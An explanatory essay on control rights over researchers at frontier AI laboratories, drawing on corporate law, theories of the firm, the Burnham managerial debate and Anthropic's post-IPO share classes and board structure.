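# Control rights of investors, compute providers and boards over researchers at frontier AI laboratories

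## What it means to control an AI laboratory

A frontier AI laboratory is a company, or a division of one, that trains the most capable general AI models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are among the best known. Their work depends on researchers whose judgement few outsiders can check, and on money and computing power that the researchers could not supply themselves. A recurring question is therefore who decides when the researchers disagree with the people who pay for the work. People have long asked the same question about companies in general. James Burnham argued in 1941 that managers and technicians were displacing owners, and his critics replied that owners kept the final say.

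A control right is a legal or contractual power to decide something, veto it, or change who decides. Several kinds of people and companies hold such rights over a laboratory. Researchers design and train the models. Executives run the company, and in young companies they are often the founders. The cover of Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), for example, lists its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and president, Daniela Amodei, as co-founders. Directors sit on the board. Shareholders own the company's stock, and lenders have a claim to repayment. Cloud companies rent out compute, which is the chips, data centres and power used to train and run AI models. Chip makers sell the hardware.

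One company can be both an investor and a compute provider. Broadcom supplies Anthropic with computing equipment and offers financing to help pay for it. Broadcom also bought about $1 billion of Anthropic's stock on 20 November 2026, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), a newsletter account that draws on Anthropic's prospectus. Google bought about $10 billion of stock around the same time, and Zinner reports that Anthropic can still ask Google for another $10 billion, subject to conditions. Assessing Google's control over Anthropic therefore means examining each of its contracts as well as its shares.

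### The ordinary chain of authority

On paper, shareholders elect the directors, who as a board appoint the chief executive and can dismiss them. The chief executive directs the staff, divides the budget and decides how much compute each team gets. Allocating compute gives the chief executive considerable influence over the research, because a researcher cannot test a promising idea at scale without it.

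Anthropic is a Delaware company. Under the Delaware Code's *Subchapter IV. Directors and Officers*, a company's board manages it or directs those who do, unless the statute or the company's charter (its founding document) provides otherwise. The State of Delaware's *The Delaware Way* explains that the board sets long-term strategy and hires and fires the executive officers. Under the business judgment rule, a court will not second-guess a decision that directors took with due care and in good faith, even if it turns out badly, provided most of them had no conflict of interest. A shareholder who merely thinks the board backed the wrong research programme therefore has no legal case, and the remedy is to replace the board.

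Holders of a majority of the voting shares can normally remove any director, or the whole board, without giving a reason. However, if directors serve staggered terms, shareholders need cause to remove them unless the charter relaxes that rule. And if one group of shareholders has the right to elect a particular director, only that group can remove the director without cause.

That second exception depends on share classes, which are categories of stock with their own votes and claims on profits. Under the Delaware Code's *§ 212 Voting rights of stockholders; proxies; limitations* (2019), each share carries one vote by default, but the charter can change this, and a class may have full, limited or no voting rights. Vice Chancellor Laster of the Delaware Court of Chancery described the charter of Bumble, the dating-app company, as giving the founder and the investment firm Blackstone ten votes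 per share and everyone else one. The investor who puts the most money into a company may therefore have very little say in choosing its board.

Under the Delaware Code, a shareholder without a majority of the votes can also count as controlling in two ways. The first is to have a right, by contract or otherwise, to choose most of the board. The second is to hold at least a third of the votes and have managerial authority, if the two together give as much power as a majority would. A founder who is chief executive and holds 35% of the votes might meet the second test.

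Investors can get a veto without a board seat. The Delaware Code's *Subchapter II. Powers* allows a company to promise a shareholder that it will not take certain actions, or will take them only with that shareholder's consent, if the promise does not contradict the charter or state law. The directors keep their offices and their general power to manage, but the company needs the shareholder's consent for the actions covered by the promise.

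Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a public purpose written into its charter. Its purpose is the "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit ...", as quoted in Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026). Directors of such a company must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the stated purpose. This legal form mainly widens the board's discretion and does not give the public power over the company. Under the Delaware Code's *Subchapter XV. Public Benefit Corporations*, directors owe no duty to any person on account of that person's interest in the public benefit. Only shareholders can sue over the balance, and they need 2% of the shares or, at a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less.

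### Residual control: who decides what the contract left open

In *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, Grossman and Hart (1986) built a theory of the firm on the premise that no contract covers everything. They divided rights over an asset into specific rights, which a contract spells out, and residual rights, which cover whatever it does not mention. They defined owning an asset as holding the residual rights over it.

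In their simplest example, a publisher and a printer agree on a certain number of copies of a book. An extra print run then becomes profitable, but the contract doesn't cover extra runs, so the owner of the printing press decides whether to print more. The two may well renegotiate and print the books, but a printer who owns the press can refuse, and so gets more of the gain. Because both sides can foresee this, it affects how much effort and money each puts into the relationship beforehand. Transferring ownership strengthens the new owner's incentive to invest and weakens the old owner's.

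A laboratory that rents a data centre is in roughly the same position as the publisher. It can use the data centre in the ways its contract specifies, and the owner decides on any other use.

Hart and Moore (1990), in *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm*, narrowed the idea to a single right, the power to exclude other people from the asset, and showed how this right gives the owner power over people. Suppose a chef on a luxury yacht can learn a new cuisine at a cost of 100. The skill is worth 240 to one customer, a tycoon, and is useless anywhere else. Nobody can write a contract about it in advance, so the parties bargain afterwards and split the gain equally among those whose agreement is necessary. If the skipper owns the yacht, the chef needs both the skipper and the tycoon to agree. He would get a third of 240, which is 80, so he doesn't learn the cuisine. If the tycoon owns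 the yacht, the skipper is replaceable and the chef has to bargain only with the tycoon. He would get half, which is 120, so he learns the cuisine because his share exceeds the cost.

The chef owns nothing in either case, yet his choice of what to learn depends on who owns the boat. A researcher whose skills pay off only on a very large cluster of chips has a similar reason to please whoever controls access to it. In the example, though, the chef's skill has no use elsewhere. This weakens the analogy, because a researcher whom three rival laboratories would hire tomorrow can leave much more easily.

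Hart and Moore also observed that an owner can dismiss one worker and keep the others, whereas a customer or supplier who dislikes how a firm behaves can only stop dealing with the whole firm. So a cloud company with only a supply contract cannot remove a laboratory's chief scientist. At most it can cut off the laboratory, if the contract permits, and lose the revenue. A company can also buy a claim on another's profits by contract without gaining control, so a share of the profits does not by itself show who controls a laboratory.

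### Contingent control: rights that change hands

Some control rights change hands when a specified event occurs. In *An Incomplete Contracts Approach to Financial Contracting*, Aghion and Bolton (1992) asked who should have control when an entrepreneur has ideas but no money and an investor has money but cares only about financial returns. The entrepreneur also wants non-financial rewards from the project, which economists call private benefits. For a founder, these could include pursuing a favored line of research or a safety mission. No contract can fully reconcile the two parties' interests, so it matters who has control, and under some conditions the best arrangement makes control depend on how the venture is doing.

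In the two economists' first version of the argument, as Bolton (2014) recalled it in *Corporate Finance, Incomplete Contracts, and Corporate Control*, the entrepreneur is more optimistic than the financier about risky investments, and the gap probably widens as prospects improve. The entrepreneur therefore cares most about keeping control in good times and will give it up in bad ones. Ordinary debt gives the lender control on default and otherwise leaves the entrepreneur in charge. Venture capital contracts can shift control in stages.

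Vauhkonen (2002), in *An incomplete contracts approach to financial contracting*, showed that the theory's main result holds only under an additional condition. Bolton himself calls private benefits a somewhat vague notion and the model too abstract for practical use, though he points to a study of real venture capital contracts that found clauses of the kind the model predicts.

A recent Delaware case, described in Cooley's *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don't Apply to PBC in Change-of-Control Transaction* (2026), shows how control of a company can pass to its lenders. MPower Financing, a public benefit corporation that lends to international students, had loan terms requiring it to hold at least $17 million in cash by 31 January 2025, and it had tried and failed to sell new shares. Two existing lenders, who held about $109 million of its debt and 25.5% of its common stock, offered to lend it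 $28.125 million through a secured convertible note, a loan that the holder can exchange for shares. The deal would also let them convert their existing debt into shares at $2.25 each, compared with the $15.50 investors had paid in 2021. Full conversion would raise their stake from about a quarter of the company to about 85%.

A separate agreement gave them control before conversion. It let them name seven directors, a majority of the board, and required their consent for issuing shares, taking on new debt, merging, changing the charter, and hiring or firing management. Other shareholders sued. In July 2026 the court dismissed the case, holding that directors of a public benefit corporation, unlike directors of an ordinary company, do not have to seek the best available price when control changes hands.

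MPower is not an AI laboratory, and unlike the textbook version, its contract did not transfer control automatically. The cash requirement created a deadline, which the lenders used as leverage. A convertible note can pose little threat to control of a company that is not short of money. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) attributes Anthropic's reported loss of about $80 billion to the company's success, because its rising stock made the notes it had sold to investors more valuable and its accounts recorded the increase as a cost.

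### Formal and real authority

Everything so far concerns rights on paper. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. One of its examples is a board and its managers. The board can always reverse a manager's proposal, but if it knows much less than the manager and their aims are not too far apart, it does better to approve.

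In the model, a principal (here a board) and an agent (here a researcher) choose one project from several that look alike until somebody investigates. The board becomes informed with probability *E* and the researcher with probability *e*. If the board is informed, it picks the project it prefers. If only the researcher is informed, the board approves whatever the researcher proposes. If neither is informed, they choose no project, because a blind choice could go badly wrong.

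Suppose the board is informed with probability *E* = 0.2 and the researcher with probability *e* = 0.7. The board's choice prevails with probability 0.2. The researcher's prevails when the researcher is informed and the board is not, which has probability (1 − 0.2) × 0.7 = 0.56. Nothing happens when neither is informed, which has probability 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24. The researcher therefore gets their way nearly three times as often as the board, even though the board has all of the formal authority.

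If the researcher holds the formal right instead, and everyone's knowledge stays the same, the researcher's choice prevails with probability 0.7, a rise of only 0.14. The rise is this small because who holds the formal right matters only when both parties are informed, which has probability 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14.

A board that learns more overrules the researcher more often. The researcher anticipates this and has less reason to investigate projects that the board may reject. In the model, the researcher works up to the point where (1 − *E*)*b* equals the marginal cost of further effort, where *b* is the private benefit of getting the preferred project. A higher *E* reduces (1 − *E*)*b*, so effort falls. Suppose, for example, that the cost of effort rises with its square, scaled so that *e* is 0.7 when *E* is 0.2. If the board raises *E* to 0.5, *e* drops to about 0.44.

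| Case | Board's choice | Researcher's choice | Nothing happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board decides, *E* = 0.2, *e* = 0.7 | 0.20 | 0.56 | 0.24 |
| Researcher decides, same knowledge | 0.06 | 0.70 | 0.24 |
| Board decides, *E* = 0.5, *e* still 0.7 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Board decides, *E* = 0.5, *e* falls to 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.28 |

In the last row, the board gets its way far more often, but the chance that no project goes ahead is also higher. Whether the board gains overall depends on how close the researcher's aims are to its own. If the researcher's favourite project is worth on average half as much to the board as the board's own favourite, the board gains from learning more, before counting the effort this takes. If the researcher's favourite is worth nine tenths as much, learning more leaves the board very slightly worse off.

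The paper also describes several factors that give subordinates more real authority without changing who holds formal authority. Superiors investigate less when they are overloaded or have an urgent decision to make. When several investors share the gains, each may leave the checking to the others. Researchers may also keep quiet rather than help the board investigate. In one extension of the model, a subordinate benefits from helping only if the board's preferred option would give him more than a fraction *e* of what his own preferred option would. This condition is demanding at *e* = 0.7.

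The Delaware Code fully protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from employees or outside experts, if they reasonably believe that the matter is within the expert's competence and the company chose the expert with care. The State of Delaware adds that directors should review management's information critically, but this is hard for a board to do when the information concerns how a new model behaves.

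The basic model leaves out much that matters at a laboratory. It gives the researcher no option to quit, because no decision in it would make quitting worthwhile. Aghion and Tirole note that a right to leave becomes relevant once the board's favourite project could hurt the researcher badly. The model also has no rival employer and no supplier who could withhold compute. It assumes that a researcher's favourite project never leaves the board worse off, so the board can sensibly approve it unseen. If some proposals could seriously harm the company or outsiders, an uninformed board would have good reason to refuse a proposal, or at least to demand evidence that it is not one of them.

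### Four questions about any lever

Any means of controlling a laboratory, whether a vote, a veto or a supply contract, can be described by who holds it, what triggers it, what using it requires of the holder, and whether anyone has used it. At MPower, two lenders held the means of control, a cash shortage triggered it, and they used it, which required lending more money to a company in trouble.

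In a variant of Aghion and Tirole's model, the agent can start work without permission, and the principal incurs a loss by stopping it. The principal therefore intervenes only when the stakes exceed that loss, so a right may change little from day to day if using it would cause its holder a large loss. It is harder to judge a right's influence when it is rarely used, because researchers who expect a refusal may never make a proposal, and a count of overruled decisions would miss these cases.

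## Owners or managers: Burnham's thesis and its critics

Shareholders of large companies rarely use their power to dismiss the board. For much of the twentieth century, economists and sociologists disagreed about why. Some concluded that managers and technical experts had taken control, because only they understood how the companies worked. Others replied that owners rarely intervened because managers already did roughly what owners wanted.

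### From engineers to managers

The American economist Thorstein Veblen made an early case for the experts in *The Engineers and the Price System* (1921). He described modern industry as one interlocking system of machines, materials and transport that only engineers knew how to run. Owners and financiers, he argued, often profited by holding production down to keep prices up, which he called sabotage. He thought a strike by a tiny number of technicians could halt the whole system, and he imagined a "soviet of technicians" running industry in the owners' place. He did not expect this soon, because he found American engineers well fed, docile and only beginning to see their common interests.

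While Veblen considered what engineers could do if they acted together, the economist Gardiner Means studied who already controlled companies. In *The Separation of Ownership and Control in American Industry* (1931), he distinguished owning a company (having an interest in how it does) from controlling it (having power over it) and managing it (running it). A child, for example, can own a business while a guardian controls it. For practical purposes, he placed control with whoever could choose most of the board, except in cases such as a bank dictating policy to a company that owes it a lot of money.

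In the largest companies, he found, this was often the existing management. A small shareholder could attend the annual meeting, where a few shares made no difference, or not vote, or sign a proxy form giving the vote to a committee. Management chose the committee, so it could in effect choose its own successors. At the end of 1929, no shareholder of the Pennsylvania Railroad held enough stock to have much influence. The largest held 0.34%, and the twenty largest together held 2.7%.

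Means and the lawyer Adolf Berle took the argument further in *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932), which they meant as a warning. Mizruchi (2004) explains that they worried about managers who were insulated from the public as well as from stockholders, but that many social scientists who later built on the book viewed managerial power much more favorably.

### Burnham's argument step by step

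James Burnham, an American philosopher who had recently left the Trotskyist movement, began *The Managerial Revolution* (Burnham, 1941) by defining a ruling class as the group with special control over access to the instruments of production, such as factories, mines and railways, and preferential treatment in the distribution of their products. Feudal lords held this position through their control of land, and capitalists held it through property rights.

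The next step in Burnham's argument was about technology. Most factory jobs had become easier to learn, but a few had become much harder, including the job of co-ordinating all the others. In early capitalism an owner could do that job himself, but by 1941 the owners of big companies usually couldn't.

Burnham then divided the people around an imaginary car company into four groups. Managers, a term he uses more narrowly than most people do, organise the materials, machines and workers to produce cars. Executives handle prices, sales and finance, and try to make a profit. Finance-capitalists, who include bankers and many directors, have stakes in several companies and may sacrifice one company's profits to help another. Ordinary stockholders collect dividends. He argued that production needs only the managers and some of what the executives do, since a car runs the same whether the company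 borrowed at 4% or 5%.

Burnham regarded scientists and engineers as highly skilled workers, not managers, and thought that Veblen had confused their work with the job of directing it. By this definition, a researcher who invents a training method is a skilled worker, while a research director who divides staff and compute among rival projects is a manager.

Burnham argued that ownership means control. Someone who owns a house can keep other people out of it, and if anyone could walk in at will, calling one person the owner would be meaningless. He therefore rejected the idea that ownership and control had separated. If control had moved to somebody else, ownership had moved too, whatever the share certificates implied. Hart and Moore later built their theory of the firm on the same power to exclude, but they meant a legal right, whereas Burnham meant actual power. Different parties can hold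 the two at a laboratory whose staff run a rented data centre day to day while the landlord keeps a contractual right to shut them out.

Burnham thought control over access matters more than a claim on the proceeds, because a group that controls access eventually uses it to take a larger share. He thought the same people no longer held both. The richest families still received enormous incomes, but they had withdrawn from industry into finance, and then from finance to yachts, estates and charity work. Meanwhile, the managers had taken over more of the hiring and firing, which he called "the very heart" of control over access. He compared them to the Mayors of the Palace in early medieval France, household officials who ran the kingdom for generations before one of them took the crown.

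Burnham expected the state to take over the major industries and managers to rule by controlling the state. He thought this change would be complete within about fifty years of the First World War. He did not expect managers to get rich and become capitalists, because only one newcomer had joined the sixty richest American families since that war.

Burnham conceded that big capitalists still had final control in the United States of his day. They influenced how much companies produced and how they raised money, intervened at key moments, and kept a kind of veto that they could enforce by removing rebellious managers. He claimed only that this arrangement was unstable and that owners were intervening less often. This makes his position somewhat awkward, because if hiring and firing are at the heart of control, owners who can fire managers still have it, and his case that a managerial revolution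 was under way depends mostly on the trend.

### Galbraith's technostructure

John Kenneth Galbraith revived the argument in *The New Industrial State* (1967). Global Policy Journal's *James Burnham’s managerialism eighty years later* treats the book as an extension of Burnham's thesis. Galbraith called everyone who brings specialised knowledge to a company's group decisions the "technostructure". This group includes the scientists and engineers whom Burnham had left out, so Galbraith's version suits a research company better.

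John Kenneth Galbraith argued that power goes to whichever factor of production is hardest to obtain or replace. This was once land, later capital, and by the 1960s organised expertise. A decision about a complicated product combines what dozens of specialists know. A shareholder or even a chief executive who overrides it has less information than the people who made it, and will often decide badly. Aghion and Tirole's distinction between formal and real authority describes much the same situation.

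Galbraith argued that the technostructure was safe from interference only as long as the company earned enough to fund its own growth, because then it did not need to ask bankers or shareholders for money. A laboratory that has to raise large sums from outsiders every year does not meet this condition.

### Being needed is not the same as being in charge

The most direct reply to Burnham came from two sociologists, Mills and Gerth (1942), in *A Marx for the Managers*. They placed him in a tradition that ran through Veblen and Max Weber, in which science and technical organisation gradually come to dominate social life. They objected that Burnham inferred that managers will rule from the claim that they are indispensable. This does not follow, since slaves were indispensable to slave economies but did not govern them. Weber had made the same point about government officials.

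A 1942 review of the book in Partisan Review argued that managers had never had trouble finding competent and obedient technicians to run their plants, and that neither capitalists nor dictators had trouble finding managers of the same kind. Even when a job is essential, the person doing it can be easy to replace, and the owner's power comes from being able to replace them.

This reply is weaker where very few people can do the work, because an owner who dismisses one of the few people able to lead a frontier training run may have no good substitute. But even that expert has to use their scarcity to obtain some right to decide, and an owner may prefer to offer money. A high salary is therefore ambiguous. On Burnham's theory, rising pay for experts would suggest that control had already moved to them, since income follows control. The critics could read the same salary as what owners pay to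 keep control.

The reviewer in Partisan Review also doubted that managers had a programme of their own. William Knudsen, a former General Motors president who was then helping to run American war production, had come up through manufacturing and closely fitted Burnham's idea of a manager. According to the review, he followed business-as-usual policies. The financier Bernard Baruch, by contrast, favoured more government direction of the economy, as Burnham's theory would predict of a manager. The reviewer also complained that Knudsen was the only manager Burnham named in the book.

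Critics also disputed Burnham's evidence from abroad. Another review in Partisan Review called his account of Germany "mere assertion" and noted that calculations of German profits contradicted his claim that capitalists there were doing badly. Glotzer (1941), a Trotskyist, objected that Burnham took laissez-faire capitalism, with a small role for the state, as the normal kind. By that standard, any growth in government looks like the end of capitalism, when it may be only a later phase of it.

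The Marxist economist Paul Sweezy rejected Burnham's thesis in "The Illusion of the 'Managerial Revolution'" (1942). He had already studied the connections among large American companies for the National Resources Committee, a government planning body. Its 1939 report placed 106 of the 250 largest corporations and banks in eight groups, several of them built around a family or a bank, such as the Rockefellers or J.P. Morgan. A company with no dominant shareholder could still belong to one of these groups. Burnham partly agreed, and criticised Berle and Means for overlooking how often banks and financiers controlled managements that looked independent.

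Sweezy and Paul Baran later argued in *Monopoly Capital* (1966) that top managers were not a separate class. Many held large blocks of shares, and the rest had to pursue profit to keep their companies growing. If so, the managers' rise would change who made decisions much more than what they decided.

Burnham's fifty-year forecast period ended in the mid-1960s, with most American industry still privately owned. Orwell, in *Second Thoughts on James Burnham*, thought the forecasts went wrong because Burnham kept assuming that whatever was happening at the time, including German victories, would continue. Hanania (2024), in *James Burnham Got Almost Everything Wrong*, also judges the predictions harshly. But the failed forecast about state ownership does not settle who controlled private companies, a question that people tried to answer by counting.

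### The counting dispute

Means classified the 200 largest American corporations outside finance, which held nearly half of all non-financial corporate wealth at the end of 1929. His results, which he and Berle later included in their book, were as follows.

| Who had ultimate control | Share of companies | Share of their wealth |
|---|---|---|
| Management | 44% | 58% |
| Holders of a legal device | 21% | 22% |
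| A minority shareholder | 23% | 14% |
| A majority owner | 5% | 2% |
| A near-total owner | 6% | 4% |
| A receiver | 1% | negligible |

A "legal device" is an arrangement that gives someone voting control without most of the stock. One was the pyramid, in which a person owns just over half of a company that owns just over half of another, and so on. With two such layers, a person can control the bottom company with slightly more than a quarter of its value. The Van Sweringen brothers used a pyramid to control eight major railways with over $2 billion in assets on an investment of less than $20 million. At some levels they held a large minority stake instead of a majority. Another device was non-voting stock. The investment bank Dillon Read controlled Dodge Brothers, a $130 million car company, through voting shares that had cost it less than $2.25 million.

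Burnham reported that management controlled 65% of the 200 companies and 80% of their assets. Those figures wrongly include companies controlled through legal devices, and the correct figures for management are 44% and 58%. The error favours his thesis, because investors such as the Van Sweringens and Dillon Read used those devices to buy control cheaply. They had separated control from most of the ownership, but they had not handed it to the people running the trains or the factories.

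Means acknowledged that the figures were rough. He had reasonably reliable information for nearly two-thirds of the companies, but for some of the others he relied on newspaper reports or on what people on Wall Street generally believed. He thought his classification of the industrial companies was the least accurate.

In 1966, the economist Robert Larner repeated Means's classification for 1963 and found that 169 of the 200 largest companies, or 84.5%, were management-controlled. Means had generally required a stake of about 20% to count a shareholder as controlling a company, while Larner required only 10%. The lower threshold should have made it easier for a company to count as owner-controlled, so it cannot explain why the share of management-controlled companies almost doubled.

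Zeitlin (1974), in *Corporate ownership and control*, disputed the evidence for both counts. Berle and Means had classified about half of their management-controlled companies as only "presumably" so, because nobody had found an owner. Zeitlin calculated that they had firm grounds for classifying just 22% of the 200 companies as management-controlled, and under 4% of the industrial ones. Researchers can miss a controlling family because families can spread shares among relatives, trusts, foundations and holding companies. Larner's count had the same weakness, since lowering the threshold for control does not reveal hidden stakes.

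Zeitlin also objected to using any fixed threshold. How much power a stake gives depends on who holds the other shares and whether they work together. Turnout alone can make a difference. Suppose one shareholder in a contested election has to win over enough of the others to reach a majority of the votes cast.

| Shareholder's own stake | Share of other votes needed if all the other shares vote | Share needed if half of them vote |
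|---|---|---|
| 5% | 47% | 45% |
| 10% | 44% | 39% |
| 20% | 38% | 25% |

The table shows no obvious point at which influence turns into control. A shareholder with 20% has a big advantage when many others don't vote, but would lose to a rival with 51%. Three investors with 6% each might dominate a company if they acted together, but anyone looking only for a single large shareholder would classify the company as management-controlled.

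A 1929 fight at the Standard Oil Company of Indiana is a good test of the threshold for minority control. John D. Rockefeller Jr. held 14.5% of the votes, directly and through his family and charities, and had been in substantial control of the company for years. When he asked its chairman, Colonel Stewart, to resign, Stewart refused and denied him use of the company's proxy machinery. Rockefeller hired leading lawyers, wrote to the shareholders and won with 65% of the votes cast. Means thought the case probably marked the dividing line between control by a minority owner and control by management, and wondered whether someone with less money and prestige could have won with the same stake.

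The vote totals he printed suggest this was a good question. About 5.5 million shares were voted against Stewart and just under 3 million for him. Rockefeller himself held roughly 1.35 million shares. Without those, Rockefeller still had about 4.2 million votes, well above Stewart's total, so he won because most of the other voters preferred him. Under a strict 20% rule, the company would have counted as management-controlled in the year a shareholder removed its chairman.

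When a company with no dominant owner controlled another through a large minority stake, Means also classified both as ultimately under management control. By this rule, a laboratory controlled by a widely held cloud company would count as management-controlled, although the managers in control would be the cloud company's, and the laboratory's own researchers might have very little say.

Some economists tried to avoid the problem of hidden owners by examining how companies behaved. Larner's 1970 book, which extended his study to the 500 largest non-financial companies, found that the type of control made little difference to profits and that executives' pay depended heavily on profits. Williamson (1974), in *Book Reviews*, called the book a highly useful contribution, though he had reservations. *The Structure of Corporate Ownership* similarly reports no significant difference in profitability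 between companies with and without concentrated ownership among 511 American corporations.

These results count against the fear that managers free of owners' control would neglect profit, and they fit Sweezy's view that managers pursue profit whoever is formally in charge. But they reveal little about a dispute between, say, a safety researcher and an investor over when to release a model, because two laboratories could make equal profits even if one followed its researchers' advice and the other regularly overruled them.

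### Setting strategy and running operations

Part of the disagreement arises because people mean different decisions when they talk about control. In 1974, the British sociologists Ray Pahl and Jack Winkler distinguished allocative control, which covers how a company raises and commits its resources, from operational control, which covers how it uses the resources it has already received. Owners can keep allocative control while leaving nearly all day-to-day work to managers. Burnham himself observed this division in 1941, when capitalists influenced the level of output, the large financial operations and the links between companies, while managers ran the plants.

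The managerialists replied that owners who set strategy depend on managers to tell them what is possible, and that over time the managers' proposals become the strategy. Galbraith thought that boards of large companies mostly approved decisions that the technostructure had already made. Burnham would have added that a power used only in emergencies tends to decay, as the Merovingian kings' power did.

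The distinction is harder to draw at an AI laboratory than at a car company. If training the next model takes several billion dollars' worth of compute, the researchers who make the technical choice of its design are also committing much of the company's capital. An investor can refuse the money, but to do so sensibly they need someone who can judge the design, and the people best able to judge it may work for the laboratory or its rivals. Larger sums also make it harder for researchers to go ahead without asking, since investors usually have to approve a giant data centre but not a cheap experiment.

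### Burnham in recent writing about AI

Burnham had become obscure by the time he died in 1987. In *Flawed Prophet*, an essay in the Fall 2025–Winter 2026 issue of the Claremont Review of Books, Mahoney describes how Burnham's reputation has since surged on the American right, especially among some of Donald Trump's keenest supporters. Several writers now connect Burnham's ideas to the technology industry, although most of them are not asking who controls a laboratory.

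Renn, in *Will Artificial Intelligence Dismantle the Managerial Class?*, uses "managerialism" to mean a society that bureaucrats and technocrats effectively rule. He argues that AI is the first real challenge to such a society, but that it may prove worse than managerialism itself. His argument concerns what AI might do to managers outside the companies that build it, if it can perform the specialised work that made them necessary. Managers could still be firmly in charge of the AI companies themselves.

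Torenberg's *Burnham, Elon, and The Revenge of Entrepreneurial Capitalism* applies Burnham's thesis to Elon Musk and other founders who run their own companies. It contrasts entrepreneurial capitalism with managerial capitalism and treats these founders as a comeback for the entrepreneurial kind. Burnham himself mentioned Henry Ford as a late example of a man who managed production, directed the business, dealt with the banks and owned the stock. He thought technical complexity had made such people nearly extinct in important industries, so their revival in one of the most complex industries would be evidence against him.

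*A Framework for Understanding the Convergence of Geopolitical Fragmentation* (2026), a paper about democratic decline and economic concentration, is bleaker. It warns that the two together could settle into a "neo-feudal equilibrium" dominated by a tiny class of people who own the infrastructure. Power would stay with owners, which is close to what Burnham's critics would expect. But this outcome also fits Burnham's definition of a ruling class as the people who can keep others out of the instruments of production, which here are data centres. In AI, those people may be landlords or chip suppliers. Burnham expected them to be managers because he had in mind factories where the managers' own company usually held the machines.

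### What each side predicts for an AI laboratory

Suppose a laboratory employs some of the few people who can do its work and needs tens of billions of dollars from outsiders. The managerialists would expect investors to compete to fund it and accept weak voting rights, and its board to approve research plans it could not properly evaluate. Investors might keep formal vetoes but would hesitate to use them, because the staff could leave and take most of the company's value with them. If Burnham was right that income follows control, the experts' share of the proceeds should also keep growing.

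Burnham's critics would expect a laboratory's need for money to give investors and suppliers repeated opportunities to impose conditions. Researchers would choose the experiments, but the people with capital would influence the size of the budget, which products came first and whether the company merged. No single investor would need to dominate if enough of them wanted the same thing. Experts who stayed in charge for long would tend to be those who had become owners themselves by acquiring votes or large shareholdings.

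Galbraith's version is perhaps the most useful. It holds that power goes to whatever is hardest to replace, so much depends on whether top researchers or large blocks of compute are scarcer at the time. A chip shortage should strengthen the suppliers even if nobody's shares or contracts change. A laboratory that became profitable enough to pay for its own compute should become noticeably more independent of its investors. Baran and Sweezy would expect a smaller change in what the laboratory did, because its managers would still pursue profit and growth.

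The two sides differ most clearly on what would happen if a laboratory's technical leader openly defied its funders, in a conflict like the one in Indiana. The managerialists would expect the leader to stay in charge or the staff to rebuild the laboratory elsewhere, while the critics would expect the leader to be replaced and the laboratory to carry on. A founder who was a leading researcher and also held most of the votes would win under either theory, so that outcome would be poor evidence for either.

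## Votes and board seats at Anthropic

Seven of Anthropic's co-founders, most of them researchers, together control 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. Under either theory, an expert who also held most of the votes would win, and the founders are close to that position. But their votes fill only three of the seven board seats. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are supposed to have no financial stake in the company, fills the other four.

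The founders' majority is recent. In August 2026, The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported a plan to give Anthropic's leaders extra voting power for the first time, to help insulate them from outside shareholders. They received it when the company listed on the Nasdaq in November. The public offering was 1.127 billion shares at $83 each (Anthropic 2026), or about $93.5 billion. Zinner reports that Google, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron, Microsoft and TSMC Partners bought another $26 billion of stock in a private sale alongside the offering.

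The investors who had backed Anthropic as a private company lost a board seat when it listed. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) describes the board in early October. Common shareholders had elected Dario and Daniela Amodei. Holders of voting preferred stock, the kind that venture investors usually buy, had elected Yasmin Razavi. The trust had elected Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan, and its fourth seat was vacant. An earlier version of the charter gave the investors' director more power, because certain matters, listed in a secret agreement, needed the approval of either that director or 61% of the board. Since the listing, the general shareholder vote has filled all three seats outside the trust's four, and the founders have a majority of that vote. Investors therefore paid nearly $120 billion for new and existing shares but got no seat that they could fill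 themselves.

### Five classes of stock

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the first public version of its prospectus, calls the structure "novel". It has five classes of common stock.

| Class | Holders | General vote | Claim on profits | Other rights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and others | One vote per share, 49.9% in total | Yes | None |
| N | Mainly strategic partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires one | Yes | Generally becomes Class A on sale to an unaffiliated buyer |
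| F | A company owned by seven founders (one share) | 50.1% | No | None |
| T | The trust (one share) | None | No | Elects and removes four of seven directors |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | None | No | Votes on certain limited matters |

The founders' 50.1% and the trust's four board seats concern separate votes, so adding or comparing them makes no sense. The founders' percentage applies to general shareholder resolutions and to the election of three directors. The trust's share has no weight in either, and the founders' shares don't count in choosing the trust's directors.

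Issuing more stock doesn't reduce the founders' percentage of the votes. In an ordinary company, a founder with 51% of the votes loses the majority once the company sells a modest number of new voting shares to someone else. Anthropic can sell any number of Class A shares, and together they will still have 49.9% of the votes. This matters a lot because Anthropic keeps needing money for compute.

A supplier's Class N stock carries no general vote while the supplier owns it. If Amazon sold its shares to an unaffiliated pension fund, for example, the fund would normally have one vote per share.

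Class E, the oddest of the five classes, has no financial value, and employees hold it only for its votes. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) describes those votes as covering specified protections. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports, from contracts filed with the prospectus, that an employee who joins a rival loses the stock. The rule is clearly meant to stop a competitor's staff from voting on Anthropic's governance. But researchers who move to another laboratory also lose their say, although they may be among the people best placed to judge what Anthropic is doing.

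### How the founders use their share

The single Class F share belongs to a limited liability company with seven members: Dario and Daniela Amodei, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish, Tom Brown, Christopher Olah and Jack Clark. They decide by majority how to vote the share. Four of them can therefore direct all 50.1%, and the other three cannot vote a portion of it separately.

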